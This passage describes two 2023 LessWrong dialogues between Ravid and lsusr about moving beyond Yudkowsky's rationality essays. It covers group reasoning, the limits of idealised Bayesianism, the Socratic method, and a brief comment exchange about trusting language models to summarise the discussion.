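Two weeks after the AI question, Ravid published the first of two dialogues with lsusr, another LessWrong user, about what should come after Yudkowsky's approach to rationality. lsusr and Ravid (2023) discuss how teachers can encourage students to doubt them. Ravid thinks Yudkowsky's essays concentrated on individuals and neglected how pairs and groups can reason together. In Ravid's view, the essays also overlooked the information contained in traditions and the possibility that some apparent biases are rational for people with limited abilities.

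Ravid's list also includes some technical problems. Bayesianism, the theory of how to update beliefs on evidence, assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs and observes the world from outside. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have worked on both problems because a real AI system would have limited computing power and would be part of the world it reasons about. Ravid didn't mention this connection to AI. Ravid separately listed some unsolved foundational problems, such as when circular reasoning is valid, and wrote that solving them would show that rationality has firm foundations, though they matter little in daily life.

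In the second dialogue, Ravid and lsusr practise the Socratic method, in which one person questions another's claim to knowledge. Ravid values it because another person can reveal blind spots that one can't find alone. They don't discuss AI risk in either dialogue. The closest the first dialogue comes is in its comments, where one user suggests that a language model could condense the conversation for readers and another replies that they don't trust language models enough to rely on one for this. The archived page doesn't name either user.
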